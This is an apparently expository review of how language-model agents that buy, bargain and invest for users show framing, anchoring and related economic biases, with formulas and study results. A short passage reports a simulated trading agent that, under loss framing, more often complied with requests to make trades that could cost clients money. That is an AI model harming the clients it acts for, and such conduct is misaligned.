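# Human-like economic biases in AI agents that buy, negotiate and invest for users

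## Economic rationality and how bias is tested in a language model

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as browsing, bidding or paying, towards a goal set by its user, also called the principal. It acts for the user and spends the user's money. Agents now choose products in online shops, bargain over prices and place investments. Their models learned from human writing, and developers often tune them on human ratings as well, so they may make human errors of economic judgement. Three of these errors directly affect spending. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. Anchoring is the pull of an estimate or offer towards a number seen beforehand. Relative thinking is judging a saving by its share of the price when only the absolute amount should matter.

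Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a printer for no more than $200. The shop has two suitable ones, a slow one for $120 and a fast one for $160. The right choice depends on whether this user would pay $40 more for the speed, and the user hasn't said. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, treat this kind of situation as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent never observes what the user wants and has to infer it from the instruction, earlier conversations, past purchases and whatever else it knows about the person. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, add that no principal can specify her preferences for every unforeseen decision, so the model falls back on some default of its own.

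If a slow printer suits the user better than a fast one, it still does when the shop lists the fast one first or adds a third printer that is worse than both.

### The rational benchmark

Economists' precise version of this intuition starts with stable preferences, meaning that the agent can rank any two options and its rankings never run in a circle. Suppose an agent would pay $1 to swap printer A for B, another $1 to swap B for C, and another $1 to swap C for A. It would end up with the printer it started with and $3 less. A seller who noticed could repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

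Where outcomes are uncertain, the benchmark is expected utility. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each a value, weights the values by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest total:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(w_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, $w_i$ is the wealth the user would then have, and $u$ turns wealth into value. The shape of $u$ reflects the user's preferences, including any aversion to risk, so it is not an error to choose a certain $500 over an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

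An agent's probabilities should follow Bayes' law, which determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose 5% of sellers on a marketplace ship counterfeits, and a warning system flags 80% of those sellers but also 10% of the honest ones. The chance that a flagged seller ships counterfeits is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Many people would guess a much higher number because they overlook how few sellers ship counterfeits.

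The last requirement is invariance, which means that the same outcomes with the same probabilities should lead to the same choice, however they are described. This is hardly a separate requirement, since the formula above has no term for wording or list order. In practice, deciding what is irrelevant takes some judgement. A crossed-out price of $240 might be irrelevant, or it might give a little information about quality.

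### Consistent, unbiased and human-like

Researchers can't observe an agent's utility function directly, so they study what it buys. In a revealed-preference test, they give the agent a budget and a set of prices, record the basket it chooses, then change the prices and repeat. An agent that picks basket X when it could have afforded Y reveals that it ranks X at least as high as Y. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), an agent that has revealed X to be at least as good as Y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, must never buy Y at prices where X would have cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

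Real choices often fail the test only slightly, so the critical cost efficiency index measures how close they come to passing. It is the largest number $e$ between 0 and 1 for which the contradictions disappear when Y counts as affordable only if it cost at most $e$ times the budget. A score of 1 means the choices pass, apart from some edge cases. A score of 0.95 means they make sense for a shopper who tolerates wasting about 5% of the budget.

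As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a model that satisfies the axioms will pass any further rationality test on the same data. But the utility function that explains its choices could still be a terrible one, and the data usually come from only one way of asking the questions.

The second limit means that a consistent agent can still be biased. For example, an agent might have $100 a month for coffee and tea and always spend it all on whichever drink the shop lists first. In a 25-month run with coffee listed first, it buys only coffee, whatever the prices. It gets a perfect score of 1, because a person who cared only for coffee would make the same choices. If tea is listed first instead, the agent buys only tea and again scores 1. The page layout determines what the agent buys, but neither run contains a contradiction, so the bias shows up only when the two runs are compared.

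A model's response is human-like if it departs from the rational benchmark in the way most people's answers do, but a model can also depart from it in other ways. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but framing moved their choices in the opposite direction. People also tend to stick with the status quo, while the 20 models tested in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) leaned on average towards change. A bias that no human shares can cost the user just as much money as a human-like one, and it may be harder to foresee.

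### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the revealed-preference test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices, 25 times. The goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The team ran each of these four versions 100 times. The model's average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke GARP.

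GPT-3.5's near-perfect score depended on how the prompt presented the choices. Chen and colleagues next changed the prompt to give the number of points that one unit costs, instead of the number of units that one point buys. The budgets were identical, but the average score fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.894 for food and 0.698 for sharing with a stranger. Averages also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when the model had to pick from eleven ready-made baskets instead of choosing freely. Both changes lowered people's scores too, though by less. The researchers speculate that when the format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split.

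It is a little unclear whose consistency such a test measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, whereas tests of language models treat the prompt as a stand-in for the budget. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role.

Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) took a broader approach in *STEER*. They broke rational decision-making into 64 elements, from arithmetic and transitive rankings to ignoring sunk costs and finding equilibria in games. For 49 of these, they generated multiple-choice questions sorted by grade level and gave them to 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with excellent results up to grade 5, but it was no better than guessing from grade 9. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers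 inside a model) could not reliably beat chance. Readers of the resulting report card choose how answers are scored. They can reward rational answers or answers that match people's, biases included, so no answer to a question about sunk costs can earn full marks under both schemes.

Newer models show the same gap between consistency and invariance. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models, all available in June 2026 and none using step-by-step reasoning, choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and circular rankings were rare. But adding a third portfolio, worse than both originals, shifted the odds between those two in every model. On a scale where 1 means no shift, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 0.503. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means the odds changed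 by a factor of three.

When the two options were the same portfolio under different labels, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one label. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. They also find that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not, so the instability shows only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for shopping, where two products often suit a user about equally well.

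### Base models, tuning and reasoning

Language models are trained in stages, and a bias could enter or leave at any of them. A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions with good answers, which makes it usable as an assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then makes it favour the kinds of answers that people rated higher. A reasoning model has had extra training in working through intermediate steps before it answers. Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter through the human-made data, the instructions and RLHF. To find out whether a stage matters, researchers have to compare versions of a model that differ in little else.

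### How a bias test works

A bias test is a small controlled experiment in which the tester writes two prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. In the anchoring test of Malberg and colleagues, the control prompt gives the model a role, for example a marketing manager who must choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a service. The treatment prompt adds a question before that choice, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model receives each prompt in a separate call, so it cannot compare them. If its answers differ systematically, the added number is the likely cause.

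The difference then becomes a score. In its most common form this is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the control prompt and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment prompt. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1 and fixes the direction, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the bias. The score lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no shift. A more general version first subtracts a reference value from each answer. Dividing by the larger answer puts different tests on one scale, but it has a side effect: a move from 10% to 30% counts as 0.67 and a move from 70% to 90% as 0.22, though both are 20 points. For a user's budget, the 20 points are what matter.

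One pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution and can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Testers therefore ask the same question many times, vary the story around it, or do both. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero and varied the story instead. They tested 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, with five versions of each combination, which made 30,000 tests for each of 20 models. They also scored a baseline that answered at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score, which ignores the sign, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models, so a large absolute score can be noise.

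Other teams measure bias differently, which makes headline figures hard to compare. For example, a 40% share of biased answers is not equivalent to a score of 0.4. For its judgement tasks, *CogBias* (2026) uses the mean shift from control to treatment in percentage points. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of answers that fit a bias, which ranged from 17.8% to 57.3% in a study of 45 models.

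### Sixteen classic questions, twelve models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has done more than any other study to separate kinds of bias. It uses sixteen questions from the psychology of human judgement. Six are preference-based, which means they concern what one wants, and cover attitudes to risk, unknown odds, time and small savings. The other ten are belief-based, which means they concern what is true or probable, and cover biases including base-rate neglect, the gambler's fallacy, anchoring and overconfidence.

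The twelve models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each family included a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Every model answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, and the team classed each response as rational, human-like or other.

One question shows how the model's answers are classified. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between an even chance of $1,000 more and a certain $500 more. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second, and that pair of answers counts as human-like. Taking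 the certain option both times counts as rational, and everything else counts as other.

The scheme is a bit stricter than the theory behind it. A consistent risk-taker would gamble both times without breaking any axiom, yet would be classified as "other". An agent that cared only about average winnings would be indifferent in both scenarios, so its choices would be uninformative. Unlike the test of Malberg and colleagues, this one presents both scenarios in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate. A model that detects the equivalence could make its answers agree.

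The large advanced models tended to answer questions about preferences like humans and questions about beliefs rationally. They gave mostly human-like answers to between three (GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B) and five (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the six preference questions. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Comparisons across generations and sizes within the same model family are consistent with this pattern.

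| Change in the probability of a response, in percentage points | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older model | −23.1 | +27.3 | +40.9 | −33.3 |
| Larger instead of smaller model | −33.1 | +21.6 (not significant) | +23.9 | −15.7 |

As these models advanced, they got better at statistical questions and answered questions of taste and risk more like ordinary people. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF explains part of the shift in preferences, but their study cannot test this because all twelve models had gone through RLHF.

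Although there are thousands of responses, the pattern also rests on only six preference questions. For most questions, a large model gave the same kind of answer all, or nearly all, of the 100 times it was asked. The repetitions show that its answer is stable, but they add little other evidence. "Smaller" is also a loose label for at least one model, because GPT-4o, the smaller model in the GPT family, scores higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge.

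These models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Later results suggest that the trend did not simply continue. The reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tended by default to maximise money and ignore risk, unlike most people. In tests of beliefs, all ten models in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still showed anchoring, with gaps between treatment and control of 7.6 to 66.0.

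## Framing effects

A framing effect is a systematic violation of invariance, the rule that the same outcomes with the same probabilities should lead to the same choice. A change of wording tests that rule only if it leaves the offer unchanged. Adding "final sale" to a coat's listing means the user can't return it, so an agent that then prefers another coat is reacting to a worse offer. In contrast, "90% of these repairs succeed" and "10% of these repairs fail" describe the same repair service. If an agent books the repair after reading one sentence but declines it after reading the other, at least one of those choices is bad for the user, unless the user has no preference. Several of the largest effects in language models come from pairs of prompts that are slightly less equivalent than these two sentences.

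### The same money as a gain and as a loss

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the pair of questions about $1,000 and $2,000 that Bini and colleagues later asked language models.

| | Starting gift | Certain option | Gamble (even chance) | Final amount, certain option | Final amount, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain version | $1,000 | win $500 | win $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
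| Loss version | $2,000 | lose $500 | lose $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for why most people choose differently in the two rows, called prospect theory, is that people judge changes from a reference point, here the money they have just received. A common form of their value function is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

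where $x$ is the gain or loss. The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. The factor 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, treat both numbers as the standard estimates from human choices.

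In the gain version, the certain option is worth $500^{0.88} \approx 237$ and the gamble $0.5 \times 1000^{0.88} \approx 218$, so the certain option is preferred. In the loss version, the certain option is worth about −534 and the gamble about −491, so the gamble is preferred. This reversal comes from the curve alone, because the factor 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version and doesn't change which is worth more. The full theory also gives an even chance a weight somewhat below one half, which would strengthen both preferences.

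Loss aversion shows up in bets that mix gains and losses. An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 gains $5 on average, but its value under the formula is about −33, so a person who follows the formula turns it down. This refusal is weaker evidence of error than the reversal, because it isn't inconsistent with the person's other choices. Still, refusing takes a lot of caution, since even someone with logarithmic utility, a standard model of a fairly careful person, should accept the bet if she has more than $1,100.

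### Bini and colleagues' results

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their choice between the two framings, as people tend to, in all 100 responses that Bini and colleagues collected from each model. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option under both framings in every response. These results don't show whether the models simply recognised a famous problem.

The models split differently on the bet on $110 or $100. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted it, while Claude 3 Opus rejected it in 66% of responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. GPT-4 therefore showed the full reversal with no sign of loss aversion, which fits the arithmetic above.

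Newer models seem to have little loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg had nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between even gambles and sure amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss factor ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. When the gamble and the sure amount had the same average payoff, most models took the sure amount, so they were cautious without being especially averse to losses.

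It is less clear that this makes the newer models unlike people. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) lists three published estimates of the human loss factor: 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. If the lowest is right, the newer models are about as loss averse as people. Before offering models bets, Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave GPT-4o the papers behind these estimates, and gave both GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices. A model could therefore pick up loss aversion from research that describes it as a bias.

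### From GPT-3 to 82 models

The first framing tests of language models used another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the other wording of the same choice, 400 people die for certain, or there is a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 704 variants of this problem, which differed in population size, probabilities, labels and order. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, GPT-3 took the gamble in 11.3% of cases with the "saved" wording and 60.0% with the "die" wording. In the original experiment, 28% and 78% of people took it. When the chance was higher, GPT-3 mostly gambled under either wording.

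In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for option A or B under two prompts. In the first, which stresses the individual, a voter who chooses A survives, and a voter who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, which stresses the group, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each prompt with a single letter 20 times, in fresh sessions at a temperature of 0.1.

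Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the individual prompt and 68.8% of responses to the group prompt. The shift varied between model families. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, the seven Llama models from 0% to 85%, and the 18 GPT models from 9% to 71%. The three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. Claude models went from 0% to 71%, but at least a quarter of their responses to each prompt gave no usable vote. The gap between the prompts was 25 points in responses with visible reasoning switched on and 76 points in those without it, but the two groups contained different models.

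This is the broadest framing study by number of models, but it is a poor guide to how large framing errors are when money is at stake. It uses only one pair of prompts, which don't state quite the same facts. The individual prompt states that anyone who chooses A will survive, but readers of the group prompt have to infer that A voters survive if A wins. More importantly, the best vote depends on what other voters will do. If everyone reads the group prompt, a voter can reasonably expect more votes for B, and so has more reason to choose B if they want everybody to live. Some of the 64.5-point shift may therefore be a sensible response to the wording.

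### Tests from late 2026

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, such as whether to make an investment. The versions differed only in how they stated a probability. One gave the chance of a good outcome, for example 60%, and the other gave the 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

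The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. Most often, a model that was uncertain when given the chance of success said "no" when given the chance of failure. This shift could lead an agent to silently drop an option instead of checking with the user. GPT-4o-mini was the least stable model, changing its answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

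Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the rate of changed answers to 6.7%. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself cut it only to 22.8%.

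Choices between a certain option and a gamble produced larger effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four scenarios, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. In one scenario, the safe option preserves $200,000 of a $600,000 reserve fund for certain, and the gamble has a 10% to 50% chance of preserving all of it. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, a 2026 experiment by Ge and colleagues found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording, though GPT-5's result above suggests that it can still affect them.

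An agent in a shop can usually read more before it decides. Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether this reduces framing effects by letting models open up to four of seven information cards about the two options. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The improvements are hard to interpret because most of the cards contained reasons to avoid the gamble. The cards could have narrowed the gap by pushing a model towards the safe option, without making it any less sensitive to wording.

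Without cards, rewording the scenarios within the same frame also changed the gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, most of their remaining gap came from one sentence, the statement that 400 people would die for certain. Its counterpart says that 200 people are saved and doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader has to infer that they die.

This sensitivity to the choice of sentences may help explain why the models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* moved in the opposite direction from people. Their average framing score was −0.336, about twice the size of their anchoring score, and letting them reason more didn't reliably change it. But that average came from only five test items, and it might have been different with another five.

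Agents that act over many steps have produced mixed results too. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a simulated bank repeatedly asked a trading agent to make trades that could cost clients money. Loss framing made the agent 15 percentage points more likely to comply. With neutral messages, it complied with only 3 of 60 requests. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), gain and loss frames had small and inconsistent effects on models bidding in auctions. On average, the loss frame made them underbid somewhat more, and the gain frame made them underbid slightly less.

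### Frames in a shop

A shop can list a chair at $103 with a $3 discount for paying by bank transfer, or at $100 with a $3 surcharge for paying by card. Either way, the chair costs $103 by card and $100 by transfer. Under the value function, missing a $3 gain counts for about 2.6 and a $3 loss for about 5.9, so people should try harder to avoid the surcharge than to get the discount. If newer models have a loss factor close to 1, the framing should affect them much less.

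A subscription for $1 a day costs the same as one for $365 a year. If a buyer feels each payment separately, the value function wrongly predicts that the daily price will seem worse, since 365 losses of $1 add up to about −821 and a single loss of $365 counts for about −405. Sellers quote the daily price because a dollar sounds like the price of a small snack. An agent can avoid being misled by calculating each plan's total price over the time its user needs the service. The two offers do differ if the user can cancel the daily plan at any time.

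A shop can word the same offer as a gain ("save $50 by switching") or as a loss ("avoid losing $50 by switching"). The user ends up $50 better off by switching in both cases, so an agent that compares the total costs of staying and switching will reach the same answer.

Other shop cues mix framing with information. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes the label "newer version available" as one of its nudges, but the label also gives the agent a fact about the product. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) presents jam as a treat or as a staple, which also gives the agent information about what the jam is for.

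Drip pricing, where a shop shows part of the price first and the rest later, is another mixed case. In the simulated shop of *CAVEAT* (2026), search results show the price of a product's basic configuration, and the price of the configuration the user asked for is only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, run at its low setting, made a worse purchase than it could have in 35 of 60 attempts, and all 35 times it bought the drip-priced product. The shop disclosed the full price before every purchase. The agent made a framing error if it had also seen the alternatives' full prices, but if it had compared only the prices in the search results, its mistake was to stop looking too early.

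## Anchoring on numbers already seen

To measure anchoring, a tester gives a low number in some runs and a high number in others, then compares the estimates that follow. The anchoring index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

where $A_{\text{high}}$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ are the two anchors, and $\bar{x}_{\text{high}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$ are the mean estimates after each.

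Suppose a tester asks an agent whether a used bicycle is worth more or less than $50, and then asks what it is worth. Over many runs, the estimates average $80. When the first question uses $150 instead, the estimates average $110. The index is (110 − 80) / (150 − 50), or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

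In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The median estimates were 25% and 45%, which gives an anchoring index of 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

The index measures how sensitive the estimates are to the anchor, but it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. If the bicycle is worth $80, the low anchor did no harm, while the high one could lead the agent to overpay by up to $30.

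### When following a list price is a mistake

A number from a wheel of fortune is an uninformative anchor because it has no connection with the thing being estimated. The right anchoring index for it is zero. A list price is usually an informative anchor because better products tend to have higher list prices, so an agent that disregarded it would ignore useful evidence.

How far should the agent move? Suppose it has its own estimate $m$ of a product's value, and the list price, after the usual mark-up, points to a value $L$. If the errors in both are independent and follow a bell curve, Bayes' law gives

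$$\text{new estimate} = m + k\,(L - m), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_L^2}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the typical error of the agent's own estimate and $\sigma_L$ is the typical error of the value that the list price implies. The weight $k$ is the anchoring index that a perfectly rational buyer would show. If the agent's own estimate is typically off by $60 and the list price by $30, then $k$ is 0.8. If the agent is typically off by only $15 and the list price by $60, $k$ is about 0.06. An index of 0.3 would be too low in one case and too high in the other, so with informative anchors the index alone can't show a bias.

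Anchoring is harder to identify when the earlier price may be invented. Say a shop sells headphones for $199 with the label "was $399". From reviews and similar models, the agent estimates that they are worth $180 to its user, but it doesn't know whether the label is honest. Suppose 40% of such labels are genuine, and a genuine one would justify an estimate of $260. The agent should then raise its estimate to 0.4 × 260 + 0.6 × 180, or $212, and buy, since that is more than the $199 price. It has made no error so far, even if the label is false.

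Now the agent checks the price history and finds that the headphones have never cost more than $199. The seller could just as easily have written $299 or $599, so the number carries no information about the headphones. The agent should return its estimate to $180 and not buy. If it keeps the estimate at $212, it is anchoring, and the user loses $19.

A tester can isolate the error by giving the agent proof that the old price is false, then varying that price between runs. If the agent's answer still shifts with the old price, the shift is a mistake. Without the proof, some shift is reasonable because the old price may be evidence of value, though it becomes less reasonable if sellers learn that agents respond to crossed-out prices and invent more of them. Opening offers in bargaining also mix evidence with tactics.

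### Random numbers and small models

Most anchoring tests avoid this difficulty by using numbers that are plainly random. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small base models: Llama 2 7B (the largest), Phi-2, Gemma 2B, Falcon RW 1B, GPT-Neo 125M and GPT-2. Each prompt described a wheel or spinner landing on a number, asked whether some percentage was above or below that number, and ended with a sentence asking for an estimate. The five questions were about the percentage of UN members that are, for example, Asian or French-speaking. Each question was used with anchors of 10 and 65 and again with another pair 55 points apart.

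Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's average answer from the probability it gave to each answer from 0% to 100%, rather than by sampling answers. This average was higher with the higher anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons. The headline effect for the anchors 10 and 65 was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. Dividing 7.17 by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of 0.13.

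This figure is a bit misleading. Valencia-Clavijo took each model's median estimate under each anchor, subtracted one from the other, and then took the median across models. The median of all 30 shifts on individual questions is about 12 points, an index of 0.22. The models also fall into two groups. By Valencia-Clavijo's measure, Gemma and Falcon shifted by about 28 points, more than people did, and the other four shifted by 5 to 8.

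The study also tried to attribute the effect to the anchor itself. Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four fields (the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number) and ran all 16 combinations of them, leaving the missing fields blank. The anchor's contribution to answer $i$, called its Banzhaf value, is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[ v_i(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v_i(S) \right]$$

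where $S$ runs over the eight combinations of the other three fields and $v_i$ is the logarithm of the probability of answer $i$. So $\beta_i$ is the average change in that log-probability when the number is added. The study then averaged $\beta_i$ over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one.

In Gemma, the high anchor usually contributed more, in one case multiplying the typical answer's probability by 11.5 relative to the low anchor. In GPT-Neo, it contributed less in eight of ten cases, although the model's estimates rose in all ten. This mismatch can arise because a number that makes every percentage more likely raises the average contribution without moving the estimate. The method therefore shows that the anchor changes the model's output probabilities, but it's a poor measure of the pull towards the anchor. It also can't separate the effect of the wheel from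 that of the comparison question, because the number appears in both and the method counts it as one field.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested anchoring more directly in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple choice, each with nine options that included the right answer and two numbers used as anchors. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number.

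In all four models, the slot-machine number increased the preference for the matching option relative to the correct one. The options span the range between the anchors, so adding the downward and upward shifts gives a rough anchoring index. The index was about 0.25 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version, but less than 0.1 for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Low and high anchors acted through nearly the same layers of each model. The anchor was itself one of the options, so a simple tendency to pick a number already in the prompt would produce the same result. That tendency might not affect an agent that has to set its own price.

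### Larger models and plausible numbers

Huang and colleagues tested larger models too, and compared two kinds of anchor. For 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave an estimate. For another 40, an irrelevant sentence came first, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Human annotators picked questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. The team asked each question 100 times per condition for most models, and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large.

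| Model | Anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The larger models mostly ignored the slot machine but still moved towards the number in the comparison question. Huang and colleagues count a shift towards either number as bias, but moving towards the comparison number may be partly sensible. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for choosing that number, and a model that doesn't know the answer could reasonably treat it as a hint. The prompts didn't include the source of the number.

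The two columns of percentages aren't strictly comparable because the questions and the thresholds for a large effect differ. The index in the table also ignores direction because the team took its absolute value. A model that moved away from the anchor on some questions would score as if it had moved towards it, and noise would raise the average.

*CogBias* covers management decisions but gives limited evidence on anchoring, because it pools anchoring with base-rate neglect, sunk costs and status quo bias. Its judgement tasks come from Malberg and colleagues' data. Averaged over the four biases, the shift from control to treatment was −2.7 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 72B, −4.3 for GPT-4o mini and −7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. None of these figures is an estimate of anchoring, since a signed average can hide large effects in opposite directions.

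*CogBias* also tested two ways to remove the biases. Debiasing instructions in the prompt lowered accuracy on the judgement tasks by 4.4%. The second method altered the models' internal activations during a run, subtracting a direction that separated prompts encouraging rules of thumb from prompts discouraging them. This cut biased answers on judgement tasks by an average of 27.9% across Llama and Qwen. But Qwen lost 19 points on general benchmarks, and across the tasks random directions reduced bias almost as much as the learned ones. The intervention may mostly have disturbed the models, so it is weak evidence that they contain a specific mechanism for anchoring or any other judgement bias.

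### Why large models passed the classic question

Bini and colleagues asked models Tversky and Kahneman's original question about African countries. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered rationally in all 100 responses, Claude 3 Opus in 43%, and Llama 3 70B in none. GPT-4's perfect record seems odd, since GPT-4o anchored on more than a third of Huang and colleagues' comparison questions. All ten models in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, including some from 2026, still showed anchoring.

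The obvious explanation is that the models know the answer. African countries make up 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%, and a model that knows this can answer correctly whatever number the wheel shows. Huang and colleagues chose their questions to rule out answering from knowledge. Confidence may matter more than being right, since Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong.

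Familiar wording could also help a model resist the anchor. Textbooks describe the wheel of fortune experiment and explain the mistake people make, so a model that recognises the experiment may avoid that mistake. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the averages because the models might have memorised it, but reported its results. All six models gave higher estimates after the higher number. Five of them shifted by 5 to 27 points and Llama 2 7B by 63, although Llama's estimate after the low anchor was close to 0%, which looks more like a quirk of the answer format than a pull towards 10. Familiarity evidently doesn't protect a small base model, and it might even make the bias worse if the model continues the text with the answers that people gave.

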